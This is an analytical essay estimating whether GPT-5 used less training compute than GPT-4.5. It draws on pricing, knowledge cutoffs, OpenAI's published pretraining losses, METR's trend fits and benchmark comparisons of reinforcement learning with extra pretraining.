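GPT-4.5 cost 60 times as much as GPT-5 for input and 15 times as much for output, according to the prices in *GPT 4.5* and on OpenAI's developer page for the newer model, *GPT-5*. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out at launch that GPT-5 cost half as much as GPT-4o for input and the same for output. Price Per Token, a price-comparison site, found GPT-5 2 per cent cheaper than GPT-4.1 for a customer who sends three tokens for every one received. If price roughly tracks size, GPT-5 is closer in size to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than to GPT-4.5.

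But price also depends on profit margins and hardware. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP to read a million tokens. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, running at 60 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed and costing $3.20 an hour, could do that for about 60 cents. So OpenAI could have sold a very large model at GPT-5's input price without losing money on input, if it had enough of the new chips, which were still scarce. Speed also depends on hardware, and users had only seen GPT-4.5 on older servers, so GPT-5 could have been the larger model even though some users thought it wrote too fast for that.

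Another clue is GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, which OpenAI gives as 30 September 2024. AI Futures Project argues that each base model has its own cutoff, set by when its developer pretrained it, and that reasoning models with different cutoffs are very unlikely to share a base. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so its original pretraining cannot have included text from that September. GPT-4.5's pretraining probably ended at about GPT-5's cutoff, so it doesn't fit well either. If this argument is right, GPT-5 has a newer base model, and the smaller GPT-5 mini and nano have a different one again, since *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives their cutoff as 30 May 2024.

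The argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer can give an old base model newer knowledge. OpenAI appears to have done so with GPT-4.1. Pokrass, an OpenAI developer, said in a 2025 interview that the standard GPT-4.1 used an older pretrained model with new post-training and new "mid-training", a stage between the two that continues training on fresh or specially chosen data. The older model was probably GPT-4o's, and a 2025 experiment supports this. *Subliminal Learning* gave a model a preference for some animal, had it write strings of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model usually picked up the preference only if both had started from the same initial parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other. AI Futures Project, by contrast, counts GPT-4.1 as a new and cheaper base model, and thinks OpenAI built the released version of o3 on it. If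 GPT-4.1 shares GPT-4o's pretraining despite its later knowledge cutoff, GPT-5 could too.

The remaining evidence about GPT-5's base model is weaker. GPT-4o can produce speech and images, whereas Willison notes that GPT-5 has no audio input or output and no image generation. Some people take this as a sign of a different base model, but GPT-4.1 does not produce speech or images either, so OpenAI may have left those abilities out of GPT-5. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 also score very similarly on some knowledge tests. Price Per Token lists both at 80.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, and lists GPT-5 at 67.3 and GPT-4.1 at 66.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPT-5 scores seem to come from a setting with little or no reasoning, which makes them a better guide to the base model. But OpenAI could have reached similar scores with a different base model.

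The evidence suggests that GPT-5's base model was roughly the size of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and probably was not GPT-4.5. OpenAI's list of GPT-5's predecessors is consistent with this, since it names GPT-4o and o3 but not GPT-4.5. Whether the base was new or an updated GPT-4o is still unclear. If OpenAI reused an old pretraining run, that run still counts towards GPT-5's training compute, although the company did not have to pay for it again.

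### Estimates of GPT-5's training compute

Training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Published estimates of GPT-5's training compute therefore differ widely.

Epoch AI gives no figure but argues that OpenAI had too little time, data and spare compute to scale RL enough for GPT-5's training compute to match GPT-4.5's.

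Before GPT-5's release, AI Futures Project forecast a much higher number. It expected OpenAI to spend about $2 billion on 10^27 FLOP, or 50 times GPT-4's compute, with post-training taking between 20 and 90 per cent of that. The lower percentage was based on the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its leading guess was that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with added reasoning training. The forecast was based on what OpenAI could afford, and it looked much less plausible once GPT-5's price was announced. Josh You estimated to Transformer that such a run would also have tied up at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 AI chips.

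Another circulating guess is that GPT-5 has about 300 billion parameters and was trained on 114 trillion tokens. If all the parameters were active, pretraining alone would have taken 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the bottom of the hardware range for GPT-4.5. If only a fraction were active, as in many recent models, the figure would be proportionally lower.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, makes the most detailed case that GPT-5 may have been a large run. Nesov agrees that the model is probably small but argues that it could still have been expensive to train. If it has about 260 billion active parameters, Nesov estimates that the most efficient way to train it would use around 31 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that planned to serve the model to hundreds of millions of people might train it on ten times as much text to improve it without raising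 the cost of running it. Pretraining would then take 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This comes to 175 million H100-hours, or about ten weeks on 100,000 chips, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. If OpenAI then used the same amount of chip time for RL, the total would be 350 million H100-hours and the cost $700 million to $1 billion. That is close to the top of the range for GPT-4.5.

Nesov calls the 300 trillion tokens this would require unlikely. There is not that much good text, so OpenAI would have had to repeat its data about five times. A partial precedent is OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI said that training it took 2.1 million H100-hours, from which Nesov infers that it was trained on 100 to 200 trillion tokens. Nesov also asks where OpenAI's billions of dollars of training compute went if GPT-5 was cheap to train. Experiments and unreleased models could account for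 most of that money, so this is weak evidence for a large final run. The scenario is best read as showing that a model can be sold at a low price even if it was expensive to train.

### How much reinforcement learning would close the gap

The headline claim can be tested without knowing how much RL GPT-5 received, by calculating how much RL would have made the two models' training compute equal. As a multiple of GPT-5's pretraining compute, this break-even amount is GPT-4.5's training compute divided by GPT-5's pretraining compute, minus one.

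If GPT-5's pretraining took about as much computation as GPT-4o's (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), RL would have to add 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 2.3 times the pretraining, to match the bottom of the hardware range for GPT-4.5. Matching the top of the range would take 14 times the pretraining, and matching Epoch AI's lower entry for GPT-4.5 would take 0.7 times. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of pretraining. The rows for 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 are the limits of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, and the last row represents a small model trained on much more text.

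| GPT-5 pretraining (FLOP) | GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 at 1.2 × 10^26 | GPT-4.5 at 5.7 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 5.4 | 11 | 56 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1 × 10^26 | none needed | 0.2 | 4.7 |

For OpenAI's reasoning models up to the preview of o3 in December 2024, Epoch assumed that RL used between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as training the base model. OpenAI has reported that it used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. xAI claimed that it had scaled up Grok 4's RL to use as much compute as pretraining. If GPT-5's RL compute also roughly equalled its pretraining compute, its total would be below the entire hardware-based range for GPT-4.5 but above the lower entry.

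Growth in RL could have taken GPT-5 further than that. About six months passed between the o3 preview and GPT-5 being ready for outside testers. At the pace Epoch cites, tenfold every four months, RL compute would have grown about thirtyfold in that time. Starting from 1 to 30 per cent of pretraining, it would have reached between 0.3 and 9 times pretraining, and the upper part of that span would be more than enough for GPT-5 to match the bottom of the hardware range. Epoch thinks OpenAI could not keep up that pace on GPT-5. That may be right, but the claim that GPT-5 used less total compute then depends on a judgement about bottlenecks at OpenAI as well as on the estimates for GPT-4.5.

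The claim is also weaker in money than in FLOP, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Nesov estimates that an hour of pretraining does about four times as much useful arithmetic as an hour of RL. If so, and if GPT-5 started from GPT-4o's pretraining, it would have used as many H100-hours as GPT-4.5 once its RL reached about 0.6 times its pretraining FLOP at the bottom of the hardware range, or 3.5 times at the top. RL at Grok 4's level would have exceeded the lower figure. GPT-5 quite possibly took less computation than GPT-4.5 but a similar amount of chip time.

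Outside estimates can also all be wrong in the same direction. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the year's Claude models on less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes RL, according to a company clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. If outsiders have also overestimated GPT-4.5's compute, the gap between it and GPT-5 is smaller than it seems, but if they have overestimated GPT-4o's, the gap is larger. Anthropic's experience may not carry over to OpenAI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).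 An estimate based on chips and days is also less prone to this error than one based on how good a model is.

It is fairly safe to say that GPT-5 did not take the hundredfold increase in computation over GPT-4 that its name implied, which would have been about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. It probably also took less than GPT-4.5, though this is not established. This would be false only if OpenAI used several times as much computation for RL as for pretraining, if it pretrained a small model on an extraordinary amount of text, or if GPT-4.5 is much smaller than the evidence about its hardware suggests.

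The share of RL in GPT-5's budget is even less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI has measured it. According to *GPT 5*, a page of notes on the model, Sam Altman said in February 2025 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 belonged to the pretraining paradigm and that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use RL. His statement suggests a shift toward RL but not how large it was. If OpenAI used RL equal to 30 per cent of pretraining, the top of Epoch's range for the earlier reasoning models, RL made up 23 per cent of GPT-5's training compute. If it used 2.3 times pretraining, the share was about 70 per cent, and GPT-5's training compute only just reached the lowest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5.

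## What OpenAI's published pretraining losses show about the two models

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, including GPT-4.5. Until then, outsiders had to judge the company's pretraining from its finished products. OpenAI tested every model on the same set of code, which it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data.

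Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure of progress and to base shared safety standards on it. As Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises the proposal, each company would set limits on loss and would not cross one until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. These aims do not require the compute figure for each point, which would help most in comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.

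### What the numbers mean

GPT-4's log-perplexity on this code is 0.91, according to Pachocki, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 0.40 (e^−0.91) to the actual next token. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 would typically assign that token a probability of about 0.47.

"Typically" refers to the geometric mean, which low probabilities pull down more than they do an ordinary average. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, the ordinary average is 0.5. The two losses are 0.22 and 1.61, and their average of 0.92 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.40.

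The gap of 0.15 is an average per token, so it adds up to 15 over 100 tokens. Since e^15 is about 3.3 million, a model at 0.76 would assign a typical passage of that length a probability 3.3 million times higher than GPT-4 did. The gain looks more modest when measured as compression, which Pachocki treats as equivalent to prediction. A model that predicts text well can compress it into few bits, because the compressed file only has to record what the model failed to predict. Dividing the loss by 0.693 converts it to bits per token, which gives about 1.31 for GPT-4 and 1.10 for a model at 0.76. The better model would therefore compress the same code into a file about a sixth smaller.

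According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, an account of OpenAI's discussion of the project, GPT-4.5's developers also regarded pretraining as compression and preferred loss and perplexity to task scores. The 2026 chart therefore evaluates GPT-4.5 using the kind of measure its developers preferred.

### Where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fall

By that standard GPT-4.5 did well. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 is the exception, which he attributes to its size. It scores about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

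GPT-5 came out four months before GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz mentions no exception in those years other than GPT-4.5. So GPT-5's base model was probably close to GPT-4's in loss and worse than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI may have given GPT-5 a much better base and then gone back to a weaker one for GPT-5.2, as it had done after GPT-4.5, but GPT-5's low price makes a second expensive base model unlikely.

The chart is evidence against the view that GPT-4.5's pretraining failed technically. The run produced a base model that OpenAI's main products did not match for about a year. The chart is compatible with SemiAnalysis's narrower complaint, which concerned only runs that led to widely deployed models. It also doesn't refute the argument about falling returns, under which the loss can keep falling. The losses don't show whether GPT-4.5 was good for the amount of compute it took.

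### From loss to budgets

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and coding. If their base models predicted text about equally well, most of that improvement must have come after pretraining. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion about OpenAI's overall progress from 2023 to late 2025.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a cleaner example. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. The scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores usually rise by 16.6 points a year. At that pace, a 22-point gain would take about 16 months, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

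"After pretraining" covers more than RL, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes that occurred within the same few months: developers used more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies spent more compute on each answer. Progress sped up around then on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, but not on the fourth, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent RL had not focused on. This result fits the idea that RL helped most where developers applied it, but it does not separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking.

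The losses also suggest that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whether or not it had a new base model. If its base was new and pretrained after GPT-4.5's, OpenAI's methods should have been at least as good by then, so the worse loss suggests a smaller run. If GPT-5 instead used an updated version of GPT-4o's base, OpenAI had done that pretraining only shortly before GPT-4.5's. Better methods could then explain part of the gap, since OpenAI credited GPT-4.5 with more than ten times GPT-4's computational efficiency. But GPT-4.5 was also a much bigger model, and its size probably helped lower its loss.

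The same reasoning works less well in a comparison with GPT-4. Training methods improved after 2022, so OpenAI should have been able to reach GPT-4's loss with less compute. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, for example, a run two years later would need only a quarter as much. Yet Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-4o's training compute is nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4o may be too high, or OpenAI may have trained a small model on an unusually large amount of text. Training that way takes more compute to reach a given loss, so GPT-5 could also have used a lot of compute despite an unimpressive loss.

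OpenAI measures pretraining loss on the base model, before RL begins, so the loss can't be used to estimate the RL budget. GPT-5's base model would have the same loss whether OpenAI then used 1 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining or three times as much. The chart therefore supports only the pretraining half of the case for a reallocation. The claim that RL took a much larger share still rests on outside estimates and on OpenAI's remarks about its reasoning models.

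### Can the measurements be trusted?

All of this assumes that the losses are comparable across models. There are several reasons to doubt that, but most apply more to the comparison with GPT-4 than to the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and different tokenizers can split the same code into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits it into 950, a later model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss of 0.96 per token and will wrongly appear worse than GPT-4.

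An uncorrected change of tokenizer could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Even a 5 per cent difference would matter, because the total improvement over those years is so small. But GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both came after the switch, so the comparison between them is unaffected if they used the same tokenizer. A developer can also avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

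According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out code is small. This matters less because every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult file would raise all their losses together. One model may still have happened to suit this code better than another. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large a gap could arise by chance, so it would be unwise to rank models with similar losses. The fall in loss during 2026 appears in several successive models, whereas GPT-4.5's good result is a single measurement, although the model's size makes it easy to believe.

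There is also a limit to how low the loss can go, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable, and no model can predict them all. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 71 per cent of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss on this code were 0.70, but only 25 per cent if it were 0.30. Since the limit is unknown, equal drops in loss need not mean equal gains in ability. The limit does not explain why OpenAI's losses were otherwise flat until late 2025, because GPT-4.5 had already gone well below that level, and models after late 2025 did too.

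Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. One reason is that the test uses only code, and developers have trained recent models on more code. A model could then improve more at predicting code than at predicting other text. Raschka unintentionally makes this worry more plausible by saying that developers can still improve their models by adjusting the amount of code in the training mix. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

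In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters, using 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. The models had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than any model's knowledge cutoff, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three results correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected the study's main finding. This supports using code in general, but it supports OpenAI's test less, because OpenAI used code from a single company, while each of Ivanov's mixes combined three datasets, and results on individual datasets did not always agree as well.

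Even if Ord is right, the contrast between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 still holds. Extra code in the training data would improve the newer models' results on a code test, and people praised GPT-4.5 more for its knowledge of the world than for its programming. Such a test should, if anything, understate how much better GPT-4.5's pretraining was.

### METR's two lines

The chart attracted most attention for the trend after GPT-5. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break where the trend changed. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model shown on the chart.

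At the slower rate, the loss would fall by about 0.06 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At the faster rate, it would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026, twice as much in under a third of the time. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now puts it at roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site.

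Two lines summarize OpenAI's average pace reasonably well but describe GPT-4.5 poorly. In February 2025, a year before the break, the company already had a base model about as good as one it would release in 2026. The flat stretch therefore means that OpenAI, though able to make a better base model, did not build its main products on one, whether because of cost, hardware or a preference for RL.

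A LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) criticises METR for leaving out the most ordinary explanation of the break, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the flat stretch reflects trouble at OpenAI more than a limit of pretraining.

Anthropic's losses give this some support. Kaplan published them on 4 December 2026, and METR then updated its analysis. According to Techkoll's account of the update, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the two curves point by point. Still, if Anthropic's pretraining was improving steadily while OpenAI's released models were not,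 OpenAI's experience is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

When METR compared the losses with measures of ability, the break in February 2026 did not appear in the ECI or in METR's own index. It should have appeared if a better base model makes a more capable product. In a research note on 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a possible explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they finish. Both indices allow models to write at length, so better use of tokens can raise the scores even when the loss barely moves. OpenAI's models may have relied on better prediction in some years and better use of tokens in others, which would keep the overall pace of progress steadier than the pace of either.

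METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. But the hypothesis fits the two models well, since GPT-4.5 had the better base model and GPT-5 had the training in long reasoning.

The timing in 2024 also fits. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present), a page of running comments, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same effect of large-scale RL arriving later.

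### What loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to relying on it as a limit. A model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant through RL, which doesn't affect the base model's loss. Large-scale RL brought big gains on the ECI and other measures with almost no change in loss, so Kaplan thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable, Techkoll reports.

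Lorica relays Anthropic's concerns that a limit on loss would also give companies a reason to push RL harder, despite the problems it creates for alignment, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. In the first case, regulation would shift spending from pretraining to RL without any change in how much either one improves a model per dollar.

Ivanov found that a simple formula based on a model's loss and its release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in ECI scores among the 19 public models. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. Ivanov therefore estimated that 52 per cent of the progress did not depend on lower loss, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent, and is not sure that the result applies to companies like OpenAI. Scores rose much faster than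 6.9 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, which suggests that loss was an unusually poor guide to OpenAI's progress over that period.

Pachocki (2026) thinks RL mostly harnesses what pretraining has created, so he would not take this as proof that pretraining matters less. In *An Alien Mind*, he recalls that a research project called RLSlow produced its first promising results in mid-2023, and he describes the achievement as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". He also reports that with better pretraining, models have become much smarter even when they do not write out any reasoning.

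Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right. A base model can have a latent ability that is too unreliable to be useful until RL improves it, and the capability score will then rise while the loss stays the same. They would disagree only if RL could teach a model things that pretraining gave it no basis for, and the losses don't reveal whether it can. On Pachocki's view, GPT-4.5 should have become a better reasoning model than GPT-5 if OpenAI had given it the same RL, but OpenAI never released such a model.

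## What extra reinforcement learning bought compared with extra pretraining

Outsiders cannot compare extra pretraining with extra RL on the same model, because they have no version of GPT-4.5 with reasoning training. The nearest substitute is to compare GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3 with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining than GPT-4o, while o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss and a great deal of RL. The extra RL improved mathematics and software repair much more than the extra pretraining did, but the extra pretraining added more factual knowledge. GPT-5 still recalled fewer facts than GPT-4.5.

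### Where each method led

The table shows percentage scores on four tests. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a code repository and a description of a bug, and must write a patch to fix it. SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers, which the models answered here without web search.

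| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 87.3 | – | – |
| AIME 2025 | – | – | 86.5 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2 | 38.0 | 49.3 | 69.1 | 74.9 |
| SimpleQA | 38.8 | 62.5 | 13.8 | 48.6 | 55 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives most of the figures for the first three models, and its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives most of those for o3 and GPT-5. The SimpleQA scores come from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's published set of testing programs, except for GPT-5's, which is in its system card. In the first two sources, the reasoning models ran at high effort, the setting that allows the longest reasoning.

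GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were tested on different years of AIME, but the two exams were about equally hard. GPT-4.1 scored 48.1 on the first and 46.4 on the second, and o3-mini's two scores were less than a point apart (the second comes from OpenAI's results for its gpt-oss models). So an easier exam doesn't explain GPT-5's 58-point lead over GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 gained about 24 points over GPT-4o on AIME, 5 on SWE-bench and 24 on SimpleQA. On the same tests, o3 gained about 76, 36 and 10 points over GPT-4o. The gains from extra pretraining and extra reinforcement learning were closer on GPQA, a set of science questions that need both knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o's GPQA score depends on how the tester extracts the answer from its response, and at launch OpenAI reported a gain of 18 points for GPT-4.5 rather than 24.

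The software scores need more care because they depend heavily on the tools and instructions a model receives. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it reported a best internal result of 61.0 for o3-mini on SWE-bench. Seven weeks later it reported 49.3, while GPT-4.5 stayed at 38.0, so o3-mini's lead shrank from 23 points to 11. GPT-5's prompt told it to verify its solutions thoroughly, an instruction that OpenAI said did not help o3. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 problems. If GPT-5 had failed them all, its score would have been 71.5, still almost twice GPT-4.5's.

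GPT-4.5 beat the early reasoning models on another coding test, SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance jobs with a price attached. It did jobs worth $186,000, against $160,000 for o1 and $90,000 for o3-mini. By August, RL had reversed that result as well. GPT-5 earned $112,000 on a subset of the jobs, compared with $41,000 for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI (2025) revised the test between the two measurements.

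GPT-4.1 does not write a long chain of thought before it answers, and it was much cheaper than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 54.6 on SWE-bench and 48.1 on AIME, beating the larger model on both. OpenAI appears to have taken an older pretrained model and added new training. Some of the improvement that people credit to reasoning therefore came from other improvements in post-training, and GPT-4.5's weak coding is weaker evidence of the limits of pretraining than it seems. On SimpleQA, however, GPT-4.1 scored 41.6, hardly more than GPT-4o.

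### Why reasoning did not help with facts

A model cannot work out facts such as a stranger's date of birth by reasoning for longer. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its SimpleQA score only from 13.0 to 13.8, but its GPQA score rose from 67.6 to 77.2. Its successor, o4-mini, scored 81.3 on GPQA at high effort and only 19.3 on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* attributes o4-mini's poor recall on a similar test to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

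GPT-5 scored about 7 points lower than GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA, but the true gap is probably larger. The OpenAI system card that lists GPT-5's score also lists 54 for o3 and 44 for GPT-4o, each about 5 points higher than in the older tests. If GPT-4.5's score had risen by the same amount, it would have been about 67, or 12 points above GPT-5's.

Post-training can still teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, so it almost never declined. The small GPT-5 reasoning model answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined about half. It made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, with slightly fewer correct answers. GPT-4.5 also almost never declined, and answered 62.5 per cent correctly and 37.1 per cent wrongly. A user who cares most about avoiding false statements may therefore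 prefer the small GPT-5 model to GPT-4.5, even though it answers far fewer questions correctly.

Some of GPT-4.5's advantages do not appear in tests with a single right answer. In OpenAI's three comparisons, human testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57 to 63 per cent of queries. It also scored 54 per cent on following difficult instructions from developers, slightly above the early reasoning models o1 (51) and o3-mini (50), though GPT-5 later scored 64.

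### Epoch AI's illustration

Epoch AI illustrated the saving from reasoning training with an example. The old approach spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new post-training techniques, a developer gets the same overall performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, or to about one-ninth.

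Post-training costs $2 million in both cases. Its share of the total rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent only because the cost of pretraining falls. The example therefore describes a better use of the post-training money, not a transfer of money from pretraining to RL. A developer that kept the $200 million run and used the new techniques on it would have a better model still. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not do this because it lacked the time, data and compute for experiments.

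Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. The scores above suggest that it varies widely, so "the same overall performance" depends on which abilities one counts. In competition mathematics the saving must have been larger, since even the small o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5. In factual recall there was no saving, because GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 despite far more RL than $2 million would have bought.

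### Why early RL was so cheap

If RL takes up a share s of the training budget, multiplying RL by k raises the total by a fraction s × (k − 1). Tripling RL adds 2 per cent to the total when RL is 1 per cent of the budget, but doubles the total when RL and pretraining are equal. If both triplings produce the same improvement, the second requires 50 times as large a percentage increase in the total budget.

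Epoch AI cites a pace at which RL compute grows tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. At that pace, RL would use ten times as much compute as pretraining four months after drawing level with it, and the whole run would use 5.5 times as much compute as at parity. From then on, total training compute would have to grow nearly as fast as RL compute, whereas Epoch AI says the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

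This explains why RL's share could rise so quickly at first, but not where it should settle. A simple model helps. Suppose that every tenfold increase in pretraining adds *a* points to a model's performance, and every tenfold increase in RL adds *b* points, regardless of how much of the other the model has had. Another dollar of pretraining is then worth *a* divided by the amount already spent on pretraining, and another dollar of RL is worth *b* divided by the amount already spent on RL. The best split makes the two equal, which gives RL a share of

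b / (a + b)

Epoch AI claims that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If that is right, *b* is at least as large as *a* and RL should get at least half of the budget. A developer who spends 1 per cent on RL should therefore put almost every new dollar into RL until spending on the two is equal, and then increase both together. Epoch AI itself forecast only that total training compute would return to its earlier growth, which it said could come from more pretraining or more RL. The simple model's case for increasing both depends on the assumption about *a* and *b*.

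### A test in chess

Nobody has published an experiment that varies pretraining and RL together at OpenAI's scale, because it would require training dozens of very large models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen and colleagues varied both in small models that play chess.

Pretraining taught the models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Fine-tuning taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, the chess equivalent of a chain of thought. In the RL stage, they attempted puzzles with one correct solution and earned a reward only if every move was right. The team ran RL on copies of models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. This let them test, for any total budget, whether it was better to stop pretraining early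 and do more RL or to keep pretraining.

With a small budget, it was better to keep pretraining, because a model that had seen too few games gained too little from RL to make up for its weak start. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for the 20-million-parameter model. The team also fitted a formula to all the runs and used it to predict the best split across model sizes. RL's predicted share rose from about 20 per cent for the 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for the largest.

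The results from the chess models support raising RL's share of compute well above the 1 per cent that was once normal, but pretraining still takes most of the compute, and the results give no reason to shrink pretraining. According to the study, once the base model is strong enough, RL should grow in proportion to pretraining.

These shares are in FLOP. Vladimir Nesov estimates that pretraining does about four times as much useful arithmetic per hour as RL. If he is right, RL that uses 28 per cent of the FLOP would take about 60 per cent of the chip time. A developer who pays for chips by the hour might therefore want less RL than the chess results suggest.

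The team also tested what kind of improvement each stage produced. RL steadily raised the proportion of puzzles that a model solved on a single attempt. When a model had 16 attempts and needed only one success, RL hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, while more pretraining often helped. RL mostly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally. On hard puzzles, it also sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had given less than a 5 per cent chance, but it strengthened the model's preference for some wrong moves too.

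This matters for the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 because the benchmark scores above measure how often a model's first answer is right. Customers usually want a correct first answer, but RL also looks best on this measure. The gap between the two models might be smaller on a test that allowed many attempts.

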